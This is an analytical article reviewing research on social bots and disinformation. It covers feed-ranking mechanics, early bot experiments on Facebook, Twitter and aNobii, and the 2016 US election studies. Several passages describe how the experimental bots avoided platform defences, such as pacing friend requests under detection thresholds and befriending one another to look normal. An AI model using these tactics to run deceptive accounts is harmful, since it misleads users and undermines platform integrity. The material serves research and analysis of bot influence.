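# How effective social bots are at spreading disinformation and getting people to believe it

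## What social bots are and how their effect can be measured

A social bot is a social network account that is run wholly or partly by software and behaves like an ordinary user. It posts, follows people, likes things and sometimes replies. Political uses go back to at least 2010, when a small network of automated accounts on Twitter (now X) smeared a candidate in a special election in Massachusetts. A year later, a more elaborate campaign in Russia flooded the hashtags activists were using to discuss the presidential election. Gorwa and Guilbeault (2018) recount both episodes in *Unpacking the Social Media Bot* and remark that the idea of bots manipulating voters had by then become uncontroversial.

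How well social bots spread disinformation and get people to believe it is unsettled. A bot can collect followers who never read its posts. People can read a story without believing it, and they can share a story they think is nonsense. Studies variously measure followers, reading, belief and sharing, and people often cite evidence for one as evidence for another.

### Bots, trolls and the accounts in between

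A widely quoted definition in *The Rise of Social Bots* (Ferrara, Varol and colleagues, 2014) describes a social bot as an algorithm that automatically produces content and interacts with people on social media, trying to imitate them and possibly change their behaviour. Ng and Carley (2025), in *What is a Social Media Bot?*, collected eighteen academic definitions from 2016 to 2024 and objected that existing definitions often include malice. Their own definition covers any automated account that creates, distributes or collects content, or that forms and breaks relationships, whether for good or ill. *Do Social Bots Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2017) reserves the word "social" for accounts that pretend to be human. This narrower definition better suits a question about deception because it excludes automated accounts that don't pose as people, such as one that posts earthquake readings every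 hour.

A troll account is run by a person, often a paid one, under a false identity. The best-known troll accounts belonged to the Internet Research Agency, a company outside St Petersburg with links to the Russian government. Journalists called them "Russian bots" and "Russian trolls" interchangeably, and Gorwa and Guilbeault point to an academic experiment whose so-called bots the experimenter operated by hand. This confusion matters because findings about paid writers don't show how effective automation is. Programs can run many accounts cheaply but have been worse than people at holding a conversation. Large language models have narrowed that gap. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) contrasts older bots, which followed scripts and fixed rules, with newer ones that write personalised text to suit the context.

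Many accounts combine human and automated activity. Researchers call them cyborgs, but there is no agreed threshold for how much automation makes a person a cyborg or how much human help makes a bot one. Gorwa and Guilbeault ask whether the label should cover someone who schedules posts in advance, or a broadcaster whose account posts automatically with occasional human oversight. In the 2017 British general election, some volunteers lent their real profiles to political automation, so software wrote some of the posts on accounts with a real person's name, history and friends.

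Some bots disclose that they are automated. X's *Developer Agreement* requires automated accounts that use its programming interface to carry an "Automated" label, to state in the profile that they are bots and who operates them, and to link to an account that a human manages. X's *About automated account labels* gives the examples of bots that find vaccine appointments and bots that warn of disasters. Reddit began showing an "App" label on the profiles of openly automated accounts on 31 March 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026). These rules mainly identify honest operators, since someone running a deceptive campaign has every reason to leave the label off. Bots with an innocent purpose can also spread false information. Ferrara and colleagues note that after the Boston Marathon bombing, false accusations circulated on Twitter largely because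 bots reposted them without checking the facts.

### What counts as disinformation

Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads in order to deceive. Misinformation is a broader term that covers such content whatever the intent. If an operator invents a quotation and has a bot post it, the operator is spreading disinformation, but a user who reposts it in good faith is spreading only misinformation.

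Intent to deceive is hard to observe from outside, and checking facts is slow. Most large studies therefore count every link to a list of low-credibility sources, meaning websites that fact-checkers or news organisations have named as routine publishers of false or misleading stories. *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots* (Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues, 2017) gives two reasons for this method. The first is that such sites exist to deceive, so the choice of source can serve as a proxy for intent. The second is that they publish too many articles to check individually. The 120 sites on the paper's list published 389,569 articles between mid-May 2016 and the end of March 2017.

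They built the list by merging several lists that news organisations, fact-checkers and other experts had compiled independently. To check whether the shortcut was acceptable, they read a random sample of the articles and could verify fewer than 15% of them. They also repeated their analysis on a stricter list of 65 sites that each appeared on at least three of the original lists.

The method still makes errors in both directions. It counts true articles on listed sites as bad, along with satire, which Shao and colleagues included because readers sometimes take it for news. It misses false reports in respected newspapers and lies typed into a post without a link. These studies measure the traffic of disreputable websites. That probably tracks disinformation fairly well in an election year when most of it came as links to articles, and less well for images, videos and plain text.

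### How a feed fills up

A feed is the list of posts that a platform shows a user. By default, the big platforms rank posts rather than simply showing the newest first. On Facebook, according to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, software gathers posts from the user's friends, the pages they follow and the groups they have joined. A lightweight model cuts these to about 500. Other models then predict how the user will respond to each post, and the system sorts the posts by the resulting score. Meta then adds recommended posts from strangers, followed by advertisements.

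X puts posts from followed accounts and posts from everywhere else into one pool and ranks them together. In notes to the code that it published in May, X (2026) gives the rule. For each post a model estimates the probability that this particular user will like it, reply to it, repost it, and so on through fifteen actions. The score is a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(repost) + …

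Blocking, muting and reporting carry negative weights, so a post likely to annoy the user ranks lower. The sizes of the weights determine which posts the system promotes, but outsiders have had difficulty learning them. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, examined the code that X released in 2025 and found all thirty weights set to zero, with the real values stored outside the release.

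Platforms also suggest accounts. Facebook draws its "People You May Know" suggestions from friends of friends and members of shared groups. Meta's *Facebook People You May Know AI system* explains that the system ranks these people by how likely the user is to engage with them. X inserts account suggestions among the posts.

A bot can use this system in three ways, and the simplest is to get people to follow it. Its posts then enter its followers' pools automatically. Being followed also gave a bot's posts a scoring advantage in the 2025 code. Bekavac and Mayer found that the default setting multiplied a post's score by 0.75 if the user did not follow the account that posted it, though X may have used another figure in practice.

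Bots can also influence how a platform ranks someone else's post. Meta lists a post's total likes and comments among its ranking signals, and says that Instagram shows a post higher in a person's feed when many people have responded well to it. Automated accounts can supply those responses. The resulting extra spread is called amplification, and a bot can contribute to it without having any human followers. How bots could do this on X is less clear, because its 2026 model relies mainly on the user's own history of likes and replies.

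Finally, a bot can change who connects with whom through link recommendation, a suggestion that one user connect with another. It can do this openly by telling one user about another. It can also do it without posting anything. If a bot befriends two strangers on Facebook, they become friends of friends, and the platform may then suggest them to each other.

### From a bot to a changed mind

Between a bot and any effect on public opinion lie several stages, and each calls for its own measurement.

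| Stage | What happens | What a researcher can count |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | A user follows the bot or accepts its friend request | Followers, accepted requests |
| Exposure | A post appears in front of the user, who may or may not read it | Views, or estimates from follower lists |
| Engagement | The user likes, shares, answers or clicks | Public counts, click records |
| Belief | The user takes the claim to be true | Answers to a survey question |
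| Attitude or behaviour | The user thinks differently of a candidate or a vaccine, or acts differently | Repeated surveys, voting or health records |

The order is loose. A recommended post can reach people who never accepted the bot, and a user can believe a headline while scrolling past it and leave no trace of engagement at all. Someone else may share the same headline to mock it. Still, nobody comes to believe a post without some form of exposure to it, directly or through another person, and that is enough for a rough calculation:

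people changed = people targeted × share who see the post × share of those who did not already believe it × share of those who change their mind

Suppose a campaign targets 100,000 people with a false story, and 10% of them, or 10,000, see the post. Half of those did not already believe the story, which leaves 5,000 people the post could persuade. If it persuades 2% of them, the campaign has changed the minds of 100 people.

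Suppose a bot campaign targets 100,000 people and its story reaches 10,000 of them. Neither number is much help in estimating how many people changed their minds, because that also depends on the share of viewers who already believed the story and the share of the rest it persuaded, which can take almost any value. If half the viewers already believed the story and it persuaded 2% of the rest, it changed 100 minds. If 95% already believed it, the same 2% rate would give only 10. If half already believed it but it persuaded 10% of the rest, the total would be 500.

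The case with many prior believers is plausible because a feed that ranks by predicted engagement tends to show partisan stories to people who have liked such stories before, and many of them will need no persuading. Each share in the product must therefore be measured among the people who remain after the previous step. A national poll in which half the public rejects a rumour does not give the right figure for the people whose feeds showed it.

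Even the reach figure may be too high. Researchers used Facebook's advertising tools to estimate how often people had seen posts from Russian-linked pages around the 2016 election, and their estimate was far higher than Facebook had first reported. Gorwa and Guilbeault report the objection that automated accounts could have produced some of those views, and that nobody outside the company could tell how many came from real Americans.

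The product is a crude estimate. It can be too low because people who see the post may pass it on to others whom the campaign never targeted, and a second or tenth exposure may work where the first did not. A story can also harden a belief that somebody already held, which the formula scores as zero. But some of the 100 would have heard the same story from television or a relative anyway, so they should not be counted as part of the bot's effect. Even 100 people might matter in a close local election.

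### What each kind of evidence can show

Observational data record what accounts did when no researcher intervened, including who posted a link, who reposted it, and when. They are the best source on engagement because they cover real campaigns and millions of posts. They are weaker on exposure because platforms hold the viewing records, and Twitter dismissed outside research on the ground that the data it supplied did not reflect what users saw. Observational data do not measure whether users believed what they saw.

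It is also hard to tell whether bots cause people to share a story. If the stories that bots share most are also the ones that people share most, the bots may have influenced the people, or both may have picked the same sensational stories independently. Most such studies also depend on a bot score, a classifier's estimate from 0 to 1 of how closely an account resembles known bots, which can be wrong. Gorwa and Guilbeault report that, as of 2018, virtually all the research was about Twitter, because Facebook gave researchers too little data to study bots there.

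A field experiment directly tests whether bots cause an effect. Researchers run their own bots on a real platform and, in the best designs, randomly choose which users the bots approach. If those users then differ from the rest, the bots very likely caused the difference. This works well for measuring acceptance, engagement and new connections, which the platform displays, but researchers can measure belief only if they also survey the same people. The experiments tend to be small, partly because they involve deceiving users who never agreed to take part. Users also talk to one another, so the bots can indirectly affect the comparison group and shrink the measured difference.

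In a laboratory experiment, now usually an online survey with a mock feed, participants see posts that the researcher has prepared. Some might see a false headline with many likes (a popularity cue), while others see the same headline without that cue. The researcher then asks whether they believe it. Good studies also include true headlines and measure truth discernment, which is how much more often a person believes true headlines than false ones. Without the true headlines, a treatment that made people doubt everything would look like a success.

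Everyone in the study sees the post, so a laboratory result measures only the last factor of the product. Participants also pay more attention than they would outside the study. Applying the invented 2% to all 100,000 people targeted would give 2,000 changed minds instead of 100.

Simulations replace people with artificial users, who follow rules about whom to connect with and when to change their opinion. Researchers can run the same network with and without bots, which is hardly possible with a real society. This helps them study slow, network-wide outcomes such as polarisation, the division of users into opposed camps by opinion or by who is connected with whom. But the results follow from the rules. If artificial users move towards whatever view they see most often, bots that post a great deal will shift opinion, and the simulation cannot show whether real users behave that way.

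## The first field experiments, 2010 to 2014: gaining followers and suggesting connections

The earliest field experiments with social bots mostly measured whether strangers would accept them. Researchers built accounts that tried to befriend or follow strangers, and counted how many responded. Two of the experiments also tested whether a bot could get people to connect with one another.

### Friend requests on Facebook

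In the spring of 2011, Boshmaf, Muslukhov and two other computer scientists at the University of British Columbia ran 102 bots on Facebook for eight weeks. *The Socialbot Network* describes a central program that sent commands to all the accounts. The researchers made 49 male and 53 female profiles, designed them to look attractive, and had each bot post random quotations from a website as status updates. The bots began by befriending one another, so that none would have an empty friend list when it approached a stranger.

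They then sent requests to 5,053 randomly chosen users. Each bot sent only 25 a day, because a faster pace would have triggered the puzzles Facebook used to stop automated activity. Within two weeks, 976 people (19.3%) had accepted, most of them within three days. Female profiles had a somewhat higher acceptance rate than male ones (22.3% against 15.9%).

Next the bots sent requests to 3,517 of their new friends' friends, and more than half accepted. The exact number is uncertain because the paper gives 1,921, or 54.6%, which doesn't fit its overall total of 3,055. The Register (2011) reported 2,079, or 59%, which does fit that total. Across both rounds, users accepted 3,055 of 8,570 requests, or about 36%. The often-quoted figure of 80% is the peak acceptance rate, which the bots reached only with users who already shared many friends with them.

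Boshmaf and colleagues explain the jump in acceptances, from 19% to over half, by triadic closure, the tendency of two people with a friend in common to become friends themselves. That is probably part of the reason, but the researchers did not assign mutual friends at random, and the people in the second round differed from those in the first in other ways. They were friends of people who had just accepted a request from a stranger, and friends tend to be alike. They probably also had more friends than average, because someone with 500 friends appears on 500 friend lists. In the first round, users with more friends had been more willing to accept a bot. So some of the jump may reflect who the bots were asking. The reason wouldn't matter to someone running a real campaign, because starting with anyone and working outwards succeeds either way.

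Facebook's defences blocked only 20 of the 102 accounts, all of them with female profiles, and only because users had reported them as spam. In a pilot study, where the bots had neither befriended each other nor posted anything, Facebook had blocked 14 of 15 accounts. Posting a few quotations and befriending other bots was apparently enough to make an account look normal. The bots also received friend requests from 331 friends of their friends.

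Boshmaf and colleagues measured the harm to privacy. Before the experiment they could see an email address for 2.4% of the people who later accepted a bot, and afterwards for 71.8%. Once someone accepted a request, the bot's posts could also appear in that person's feed, but nobody recorded how many of the 3,055 saw the quotations. The bots averaged about 30 human friends each, so a campaign would have needed a great many bots, or people sharing the posts, to reach a large audience.

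### A contest for 500 Twitter users

A few months earlier, in February 2011, a Boston research group called the Web Ecology Project had held a contest on Twitter. Three teams wrote bots that targeted the same 500 users. A team scored one point for each target who followed its main bot and three for each tweet in which a target mentioned the bot, and it lost 15 points if Twitter shut the bot down. *Socialbots*, by Hwang, Pearce and Nanis, includes an account of the contest by two members of the winning team.

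Their bot, James M. Titus, posed as a young man from New Zealand. It followed all 500 targets, promoted a blog of cat photographs and tweeted notes about its day that the team had written in advance. The blog suited the targets because the core of the group was fond of cats, according to The Atlantic's *Are You Following a Bot?* (2011). After a week the rules allowed changes, and the team had the bot ask targets random questions. It answered their replies a couple of hours later with a stock phrase such as "right on baby!" Some of these conversations ran to half a dozen exchanges.

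A rival team launched an account that warned the targets about James. The warning helped James, because users then tweeted at James to ask whether it was a bot, and each of those tweets was worth three points.

James won with 701 points, from 107 followers and 198 mentions. The second-place bot scored 183 with 99 followers, and the last-place bot scored 170 with 119, the most followers of the three. Between 20% and 24% of the targets followed each bot, although the bots behaved quite differently. James gained 75 of its followers on the first day, before it could hold a conversation. Its chatter brought in mentions, including the suspicious ones, but made no visible difference to how many people followed it.

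The targets were also more likely to respond than most Twitter users. Tim Hwang, who directed the Web Ecology Project, told the radio programme On the Media that they were very active on Twitter. Wagner, Mitter and colleagues (2012), in *When social bots attack*, modelled which targets responded to the bots and found that people who were more open to social contact were more likely to do so. A fifth is therefore probably too high for Twitter users in general.

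### Which bots won followers

The contest couldn't show what made a bot successful, because the three bots differed in too many ways at once. Freitas, Benevenuto and colleagues (2016), in *An empirical study of socialbot infiltration strategies in the Twitter social network*, ran 120 bots on Twitter for a month and systematically varied the profile's gender, how active the bot was, and how it produced its tweets.

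The more active bots were active at random intervals of up to an hour, the less active ones at intervals of up to two hours. Each time, a bot posted or retweeted something and followed between one and five of its targets. All the bots were inactive at night, Pacific time. Half of them posted other people's tweets as their own, after checking that each contained at least one word popular among the targets. The other half mixed such tweets with text from a Markov generator. This is a simple program that picks each word according to how often it followed the preceding words in a sample of real text, in this case the targets' recent tweets. The generated text was often nonsense, such as "take me to fernandos and you'll see".

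The researchers also compared three groups of 200 targets: randomly selected active, English-speaking users; software developers with no particular connection to one another; and software developers who followed each other closely. The bots differed in three either-or choices, which made eight kinds of bot, and each target group got five bots of each kind.

Twitter suspended 38 of the 120 bots. Most were among the last 30 or so created, and Freitas and colleagues suspect that Twitter had by then noticed many new accounts coming from the same block of internet addresses. Twitter was also more likely to suspend bots that used the Markov generator. It suspended few of the early bots that only reposted other people's tweets.

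Over the month the bots gained 4,601 follows from 1,952 different users. An earlier version of the study, *Reverse Engineering Socialbot Infiltration Strategies in Twitter* (2014), reported 4,999 follows from the same number of users. The later figure leaves out follows from the study's other bots, which may explain the difference. More than a fifth of the bots passed 100 followers, when 46% of Twitter users had fewer than 100.

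These numbers don't give an acceptance rate, because the bots had only 600 targets between them. At least 1,352 of the 1,952 followers, or 69%, were accounts they had not set out to reach. Some of these were probably bots too. Freitas and colleagues attributed a dip in follower counts after the first few days to automated accounts that followed their bots and unfollowed when they got no follow in return. Bot followers are of no use to a disinformation campaign, except perhaps to make its follower count more convincing.

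To find out which choices mattered, the researchers fitted an equation of this form to the results for each target group:

followers = Q₀ + Q₁ × gender + Q₂ × activity + Q₃ × posting method + terms for combinations

Q₀ is the average number of followers, and each choice takes the value −1 or +1. Q₂ is large if very active bots gain many more followers than less active ones. The researchers used the fitted equation to calculate what share of the variation in followers each choice accounted for.

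Activity accounted for the largest share of the variation in all three groups, at 62% among bots that approached random users, 73% among those that approached unconnected developers and 49% among those that approached close-knit developers. Gender accounted for 21% in the close-knit group, where female profiles did better, and for very little in the other two. The smaller percentages are not very reliable. In each group the shares add up to 100% because the method divides up all the differences among eight averages and attributes none of them to chance. Each average came from at most five bots, and the analysis left out those that Twitter had suspended.

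The bots gained the most followers among unconnected developers and the fewest among close-knit ones. A common interest seems to have helped, while a tight community was harder to enter. This is somewhat at odds with the Facebook result, where acceptance rates were higher when there were shared friends. However, the close-knit developers were also more prominent and had larger followings, and such people may be choosier about whom they follow back.

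The bots drew 1,991 likes, retweets, replies and other responses. Surprisingly, bots that generated half their tweets with the Markov generator got more responses than those that only reposted. Freitas and colleagues conclude that Twitter users couldn't tell generated tweets from human ones, possibly because so many human tweets were ungrammatical. But it is equally possible that some users replied because a tweet made no sense.

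The study also reports that bots became "influential", meaning that they scored well on Klout, a commercial rating from 1 to 100 based on followers, retweets and similar counts. The best bot reached 42 in a month, slightly above a data scientist at IBM Research. Freitas and colleagues take this as a reason to distrust such ratings, and they seem right. The score is also not evidence that the bot changed anyone's mind.

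### An empty profile among book lovers

One of the early experiments began by accident. aNobii was a social network for readers, popular in Italy, where users listed their books, joined groups and wrote on each other's public message walls. From September 2009, a team at the University of Turin collected data from it with a crawler, a program that opened every profile it could reach about every two weeks. Some pages were visible only to members, so the team gave the crawler an account. The account had no picture, books or description, and the site named it "lajello" after the first part of the owner's email address.

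In *People are Strange when you're a Stranger*, Aiello, Deplano and colleagues (2014) used a crawler named lajello that visited tens of thousands of aNobii profiles every two weeks. In July 2010 aNobii changed its default settings so that every visit was recorded in a guestbook that the profile's owner could read. Users saw lajello's visits and began writing to it, and the researchers kept the crawler running to see what would happen.

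By the end of the experiment, lajello had received 2,435 public messages from 1,263 people, more than 200 private messages and over 66,000 visits to its blank page. Only one user, a well-known writer, had received public messages from more people. Users had also created 211 links to lajello, which placed it in the top 0.3% of the network. It wrote nothing until the last phase of the experiment, which added more than 400 of the messages.

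The visits very likely caused this popularity. Messages arrived in bursts after each round of visits and then died away. When the researchers switched the crawler off from February to September 2011, people almost stopped writing, and when they switched it on again, messages resumed at the old pace. If the account had been growing famous by word of mouth, messages would have kept arriving during the break.

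Still, the network grew from about 87,000 to 180,000 members during the experiment, so only around 1% ever wrote to lajello. It ranked high in large part because the typical user received so little attention. But 1% may be plenty for a campaign meant to attract the attention of a few active people. Many of those who wrote thought lajello was a person, and rumours that it was a robot spread only towards the end.

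### How the bot chose whom to recommend

The researchers then tested whether lajello could get people to act on link recommendations. The bot would write on a user's wall and suggest adding a particular other user as a contact.

To make good suggestions, the researchers trained a classifier, a program that learns from past examples to sort cases into categories. For each user, it covered only the contacts of that user's contacts and estimated whether a link was likely. It used eight features, three of which measured shared contacts in different ways.

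- The number of common neighbours is 3.
- The triangle overlap is the share of Anna's contacts who link to Bruno, here 3/10 = 0.3.
- Resource allocation gives more weight to shared contacts who have few links of their own. If the three link to 5, 10 and 50 people, it is (1/5 + 1/10 + 1/50) / 10 = 0.032.

Three more features compared the two users' contact lists, libraries and groups. The last two features were whether Bruno already linked to Anna and the size of the smallest group they shared.

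Aiello and colleagues tested the classifier on 20,000 pairs of users, half of which had linked to each other in the autumn of 2010. It would rank a linked pair above an unlinked one about 82% of the time. For each user due to get a real recommendation, the bot picked the candidate with the classifier's highest confidence score.

The recipients were Italian users. Half had written on lajello's wall at least once. Aiello and colleagues call these people followers, although they had not necessarily linked to the bot. The other half had never written to it but had at least ten books in their library, which excluded people who had signed up and left. The researchers randomly assigned recipients to get either the classifier's best suggestion or a random name, which made four groups. For a fifth group, they took a quarter of the suggested pairs and sent the matching suggestion to the other person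 as well.

The five groups were equal in size and totaled about 3,000 suggestions. A program wrote a differently worded message in Italian for each, and lajello posted them all during the night of 8 November 2011.

### What the 52% means

Far fewer than half the people in this experiment took the bot's advice. The result that people remember is 52%, which Aiello and colleagues call a success ratio, and it is easy to misread as the share who did.

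The 52% is a share of the 361 users who made at least one new link in the 36 hours after the messages went out. That is about 188 people, for a success rate of about 6% across roughly 3,000 suggestions.

The smaller group is a poor base for a percentage because following the bot's suggestion automatically put a person in that group. If only one person had followed a suggestion and nobody had made any other link that day, the same calculation would have given 100%.

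On the other hand, 6% may be too low an estimate of what the bot could have achieved. The site's administrators suspended lajello soon afterwards and deleted its messages. Some recipients probably hadn't logged in by then, and others might have acted later.

A few of the 188 might have made the same link without any message, because the classifier was built to find pairs who were likely to connect. The cleanest check would have been a group for whom the software picked a contact but the bot sent no message, which the experiment lacked. The random suggestions still provide evidence that the messages had an effect. They produced 11% of the successes, or about 21 links from some 1,200 messages, a little under 2%. The average aNobii user linked to fewer than nine people in total, so the chance that someone would add a particular random user within 36 hours without being prompted was close to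 nil. The bot must therefore have caused nearly all of those 21 links.

Suggestions from the classifier succeeded at least twice as often as random ones. The researchers decided by chance which users got which kind, so the difference is solid evidence that well-chosen recommendations work better than arbitrary ones. Users also seem to have been fairly sensible, since they mostly ignored the bot when its advice was bad.

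The comparison between people who had written to lajello and people who hadn't is much weaker. Good suggestions did far better among those who had written, which Aiello and colleagues attribute to the bot's popularity making it persuasive. But users chose whether to write. Anyone who writes on a stranger's empty wall is likely to be sociable, log in often and enjoy adding contacts, and might have taken the same advice from any account. To show that lajello's popularity mattered, the researchers would have needed a second blank account, with no history on the site, to send the same messages to similar people.

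Suggestions also worked better when both people received one. Aiello and colleagues think this started conversations between the two. Some users may also have seen that someone had just added them and added that person back out of courtesy, since about half of all links on aNobii were mutual.

### The quarrel over lajello

The messages drew more than 400 replies on lajello's wall within 36 hours, about ten times as many as in any earlier burst. Users argued about whether the bot's behaviour was acceptable, and some said they felt watched. They soon formed two opposed groups. One, whose Italian name means "Hands off lajello", reached 102 members. The other, named after lajello's unrequested suggestions, had 72.

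Of the social links among members of these groups, 74% ran between people in the same camp. When the researchers rewired the network at random, keeping the number of links each person had made, the figure fell to 52%. For messages, 71% stayed inside a camp, compared with 49% in the rewired version. Software found more than two clusters in the social network. The researchers merged these into two sides according to which camp most people in each cluster had joined, and 80% of the members then fell on the side that matched their group. This merging favours a good match, so the 80% is weaker evidence than the 74%.

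This episode doesn't prove that a bot can polarise a community, although critics of social bots sometimes cite it as proof. Aiello and colleagues published no comparison of the camps before and after November 2011, so their figures can't show that the bot pulled anyone apart. They believe the two clusters existed before the quarrel and that the bot only revealed them. If so, the 74% reflects people taking sides along existing friendships. The quarrel was also about the bot itself rather than politics or a news story, and lajello had expressed no opinion that anyone could adopt.

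The episode suggests that an outsider could start a quarrel in a community and that the community might split along existing lines. It doesn't show whether such a quarrel would last or spread to subjects people care about more, and only 174 people had joined the two groups. Later experiments tested political division directly.

### Introducing strangers on Twitter

After the Socialbots contest, Hwang and two colleagues set up the Pacific Social Architecting Corporation, or PacSocial, to find out whether bots could deliberately build connections. Communications of the ACM's *Researchers Use Social Bots To Expand Twitter Networks and Influence People* describes their 2011 field test. They tracked 2,700 Twitter users in nine groups of 300, and for the first 33 days they only observed them. They then released one bot into each group for 21 days. The bots tried to connect the group's members,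 for example by telling one user to check out another they might find interesting.

New follows rose from 626 to 901 a day, an increase of 43%. Hwang called the result "totally shocking". He suggested that bots could lead classical music fans to appreciate jazz by linking their network to that of jazz fans, or help smokers quit by connecting them with people who had succeeded.

Every group got its bot at the same time, so the test can't separate the bots' effect from that of anything else that changed between the two periods it compares. A big news event might have sent people looking for new accounts to follow, or Twitter might have improved its suggestions. PacSocial could have addressed this by leaving four of the nine groups without a bot for all 54 days. Comparing the change in follows between the groups with and without bots would then have shown how much the bots added.

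Mitter, Wagner and Strohmaier (2013), who had taken no part in PacSocial's test, used its data in *Understanding The Impact Of Socialbot Attacks In Online Social Networks* to study how the new links between targets had come about. Some pairs had already interacted directly before they linked. For the others, the researchers looked for a mediator, a third account that had connected the pair indirectly, for instance by recommending one to the other. The mediator could be a human target, a bot or both. The table gives the number of new links per day across all nine groups. Its last column covers a longer period because the bots stayed active after the test had officially ended.

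| What came before the new link | Without bots | With bots, 21 days | With bots, longer window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contact between the two users | 2.12 | 2.71 | 2.55 |
| A human mediator only | 1.49 | 1.81 | 1.46 |
| A bot mediator only | 0 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| Both a human and a bot | 0 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| No mediator in the data | 1.88 | 2.48 | 1.79 |
| All new links | 5.49 | 7.62 | 6.76 |

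Mitter and colleagues set aside the links in the first row, reasoning that those users already knew each other. Of the remaining links formed during the 21 days, about 7% came after mediation by a bot alone and another 6% after mediation by both a bot and a human. In the longer window, the combined share rose to about 23%. Mitter and colleagues concluded that the bots' observable effect in the original test was rather low, and found no evidence that the bots had caused the dramatic increase.

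The rows of the table support this for the first three weeks. New links rose by 2.13 a day, and links with any bot in the chain account for only 0.62 of that increase. Links after direct contact, links through humans and links with no traceable cause also became more common, as would be expected if something outside the experiment was making people more sociable. But the bots may have caused some of these links too. If a bot named two users in one tweet and they started talking to each other, the resulting link would have counted as direct contact.

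The bots look more effective over the longer window. Links through humans and links with no mediator fell back to roughly their level before the test, while links that followed a bot's mediation rose to almost one a day and made up most of the remaining increase. This is still only suggestive, because a bot's recommendation may not have caused the link that followed it, but it fits the idea that introductions take a while to work.

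PacSocial's figures are more than a hundred times higher than those in the re-analysis by Mitter and colleagues, although both describe the same users and show a similar proportional rise (43% and 39%). The reason isn't clear, but PacSocial may have counted every account that the 2,700 users followed, while Mitter and colleagues counted only links between targets. PacSocial's figures give an increase of nearly 6,000 follows in three weeks, compared with about 45 in the re-analysis, of which perhaps 13 had a bot somewhere in the chain.

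In the re-analysis, 192 of the 2,700 targets (7%) followed a bot, which may be the most realistic acceptance rate for Twitter in this period. It is about a third of the rate in the contest, where the organisers had picked talkative people.

### What the bots posted

When the Freitas study first appeared, MIT Technology Review's *How Advanced Socialbots Have Infiltrated Twitter* reported the bots' follower counts and warned that a similar bot could spread false rumours about a candidate and influence an election. Neither the Freitas study nor the other experiments tested this. The Facebook bots posted quotations, James M. Titus posted about cats, and lajello posted nothing until it began recommending people to each other.

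The experiments are good evidence that bots could easily gain followers and friends. Between 7% and more than half of the people they approached agreed to follow or befriend them, depending on the platform and on who was approached, and simple tricks kept most of the accounts running for weeks. The evidence that bots could get users to connect with each other is weaker, consisting of about 188 links on a site for book lovers and a disputed increase in connections on Twitter.

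Even the aNobii result is hard to apply to false news, because a user can accept a bot's introduction to another reader without believing anything the bot says. Adding a contact takes one click and is easy to undo, and lajello's better suggestions were of people the user might well have liked. Someone who hears a false claim about a candidate may already have an opinion on the matter or may not trust the source.

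The researchers had ethical reasons not to test whether bots could spread disinformation and get people to believe it. Freitas and colleagues reported that their bots posted no malicious content and that the text generator couldn't produce links. The tweets their bots copied from strangers may have contained a few falsehoods, since the only filter was a list of popular words, but nobody asked the followers what they had read or whether they believed it.

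## The 2016 US election studies: how much bots added to the spread of false news

Bots became a political subject after the November 2016 US presidential election. House and Senate committees investigated Russian interference, and in February 2018 a grand jury indicted 13 Russians for, among other things, using social media accounts to influence the debate. Ferrara's *How Twitter bots affected the US presidential campaign* discusses the indictment alongside earlier research that had found large numbers of bots in the same debate.

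For *Social bots distort the 2016 U.S. Presidential election online discussion*, Bessi and Ferrara (2016) collected 20.7 million election tweets from the last weeks of the campaign and scored the 50,000 most active accounts on how likely they were to be bots. From these scores, they estimated that about 400,000 of the 2.8 million accounts in the dataset were bots, and that bots had posted nearly a fifth of the tweets.

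But a bot's tweet could contain anything from an invented scandal to the time of a rally. Two 2018 studies looked at false news directly. One concluded that bots played a disproportionate part in spreading it, and the other concluded that it spread further than the truth because of people, not bots.

### 6% of accounts, 31% of tweets

Shao and colleagues collected every public tweet that linked to an article from their 120 low-credibility sources in the ten months around the election, a total of 13.6 million tweets. They started with 71 sites and added the other 49, including Breitbart, only in mid-December, so their data on the campaign itself cover only the first 71. Most articles got little attention, but a few went viral. For example, an invented report that Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman practised occult rituals, published four days before the election, appeared in more than 30,000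 tweets.

To find out how much of this came from bots, they drew 1,000 accounts at random from those that had tweeted at least one of the links. They scored the accounts with Botometer, their own laboratory's classifier, which uses more than a thousand features of an account. They could score only 915, because the other 85 had gone private or no longer existed. They counted any account that scored above 0.5 as a likely bot, although researchers dispute how reliable such scores are.

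Of the 915, 54 were likely bots, or 6%. These accounts had posted 3,587 of the sample's 11,656 tweets with low-credibility links, or 31%.

The 31% figure therefore comes from just 54 accounts, which posted an average of 66 links each, compared with about 9 for the rest. Some accounts in the full data posted the same article hundreds or thousands of times, so including one or two more or fewer very active bots in the sample could have changed the figure considerably. The missing accounts also outnumber the bots, and if Twitter had suspended many of them for automation, the true share was higher.

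Whether 31% is a large share depends on the comparison. Likely bots posted only four of the sample's 598 tweets linking to fact-checks, but this doesn't show that bots in general favor bad information, because the researchers had picked accounts that shared low-credibility articles. A bot that posted only fact-checks could not have been in the sample. Pew Research Center (2018) found that automated accounts posted the majority of links to popular websites of many kinds. Pew's slightly lower cut-off for calling an account automated raises its figure somewhat, but 31% still doesn't look remarkable by comparison. Bots post a lot of links of every kind, and many are harmless, such as those from a newspaper's automatic feed. A preliminary comparison by Shao and colleagues suggested that bots supported mainstream news less systematically than low-credibility articles, but they left the question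 open.

They also tried to score the 1,000 accounts that had posted the most low-credibility links, which they call super-spreaders. Of the 961 they could score, 33% were likely bots, more than five times the rate in the random sample, and the rest were probably people. The higher rate among super-spreaders is also a reason to doubt the estimate of 400,000 bots in the election debate, because Bessi and Ferrara assumed that bots were as common among occasional posters as among the most active 50,000.

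### Sharing in the first seconds

A bot that posts a link adds one tweet to the total. The bot matters more if it also gets people to post the link, and Shao and colleagues looked for ways this might happen.

One is early sharing. They took the 1,000 most viral stories and 60,000 of the accounts that had shared them, and looked at who shared each story in the hour after it first appeared on Twitter. Likely bots were most common in the first few seconds. According to Science News' *How Twitter bots get people to spread fake news*, at least half of the accounts sharing a story in those seconds were likely bots, and after ten seconds most were people. V.S. Subrahmanian, a computer scientist who was not involved in the study, told the magazine that the bots were "giving that first big push".

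Shao and colleagues observed that bots shared articles early, but they call it a conjecture that this exposes more users to an article and so makes it likelier to go viral. The bots may have been early simply because software is fast. A program that watches a website and tweets each new article will nearly always be among the first to share it, whether or not anybody notices the tweet.

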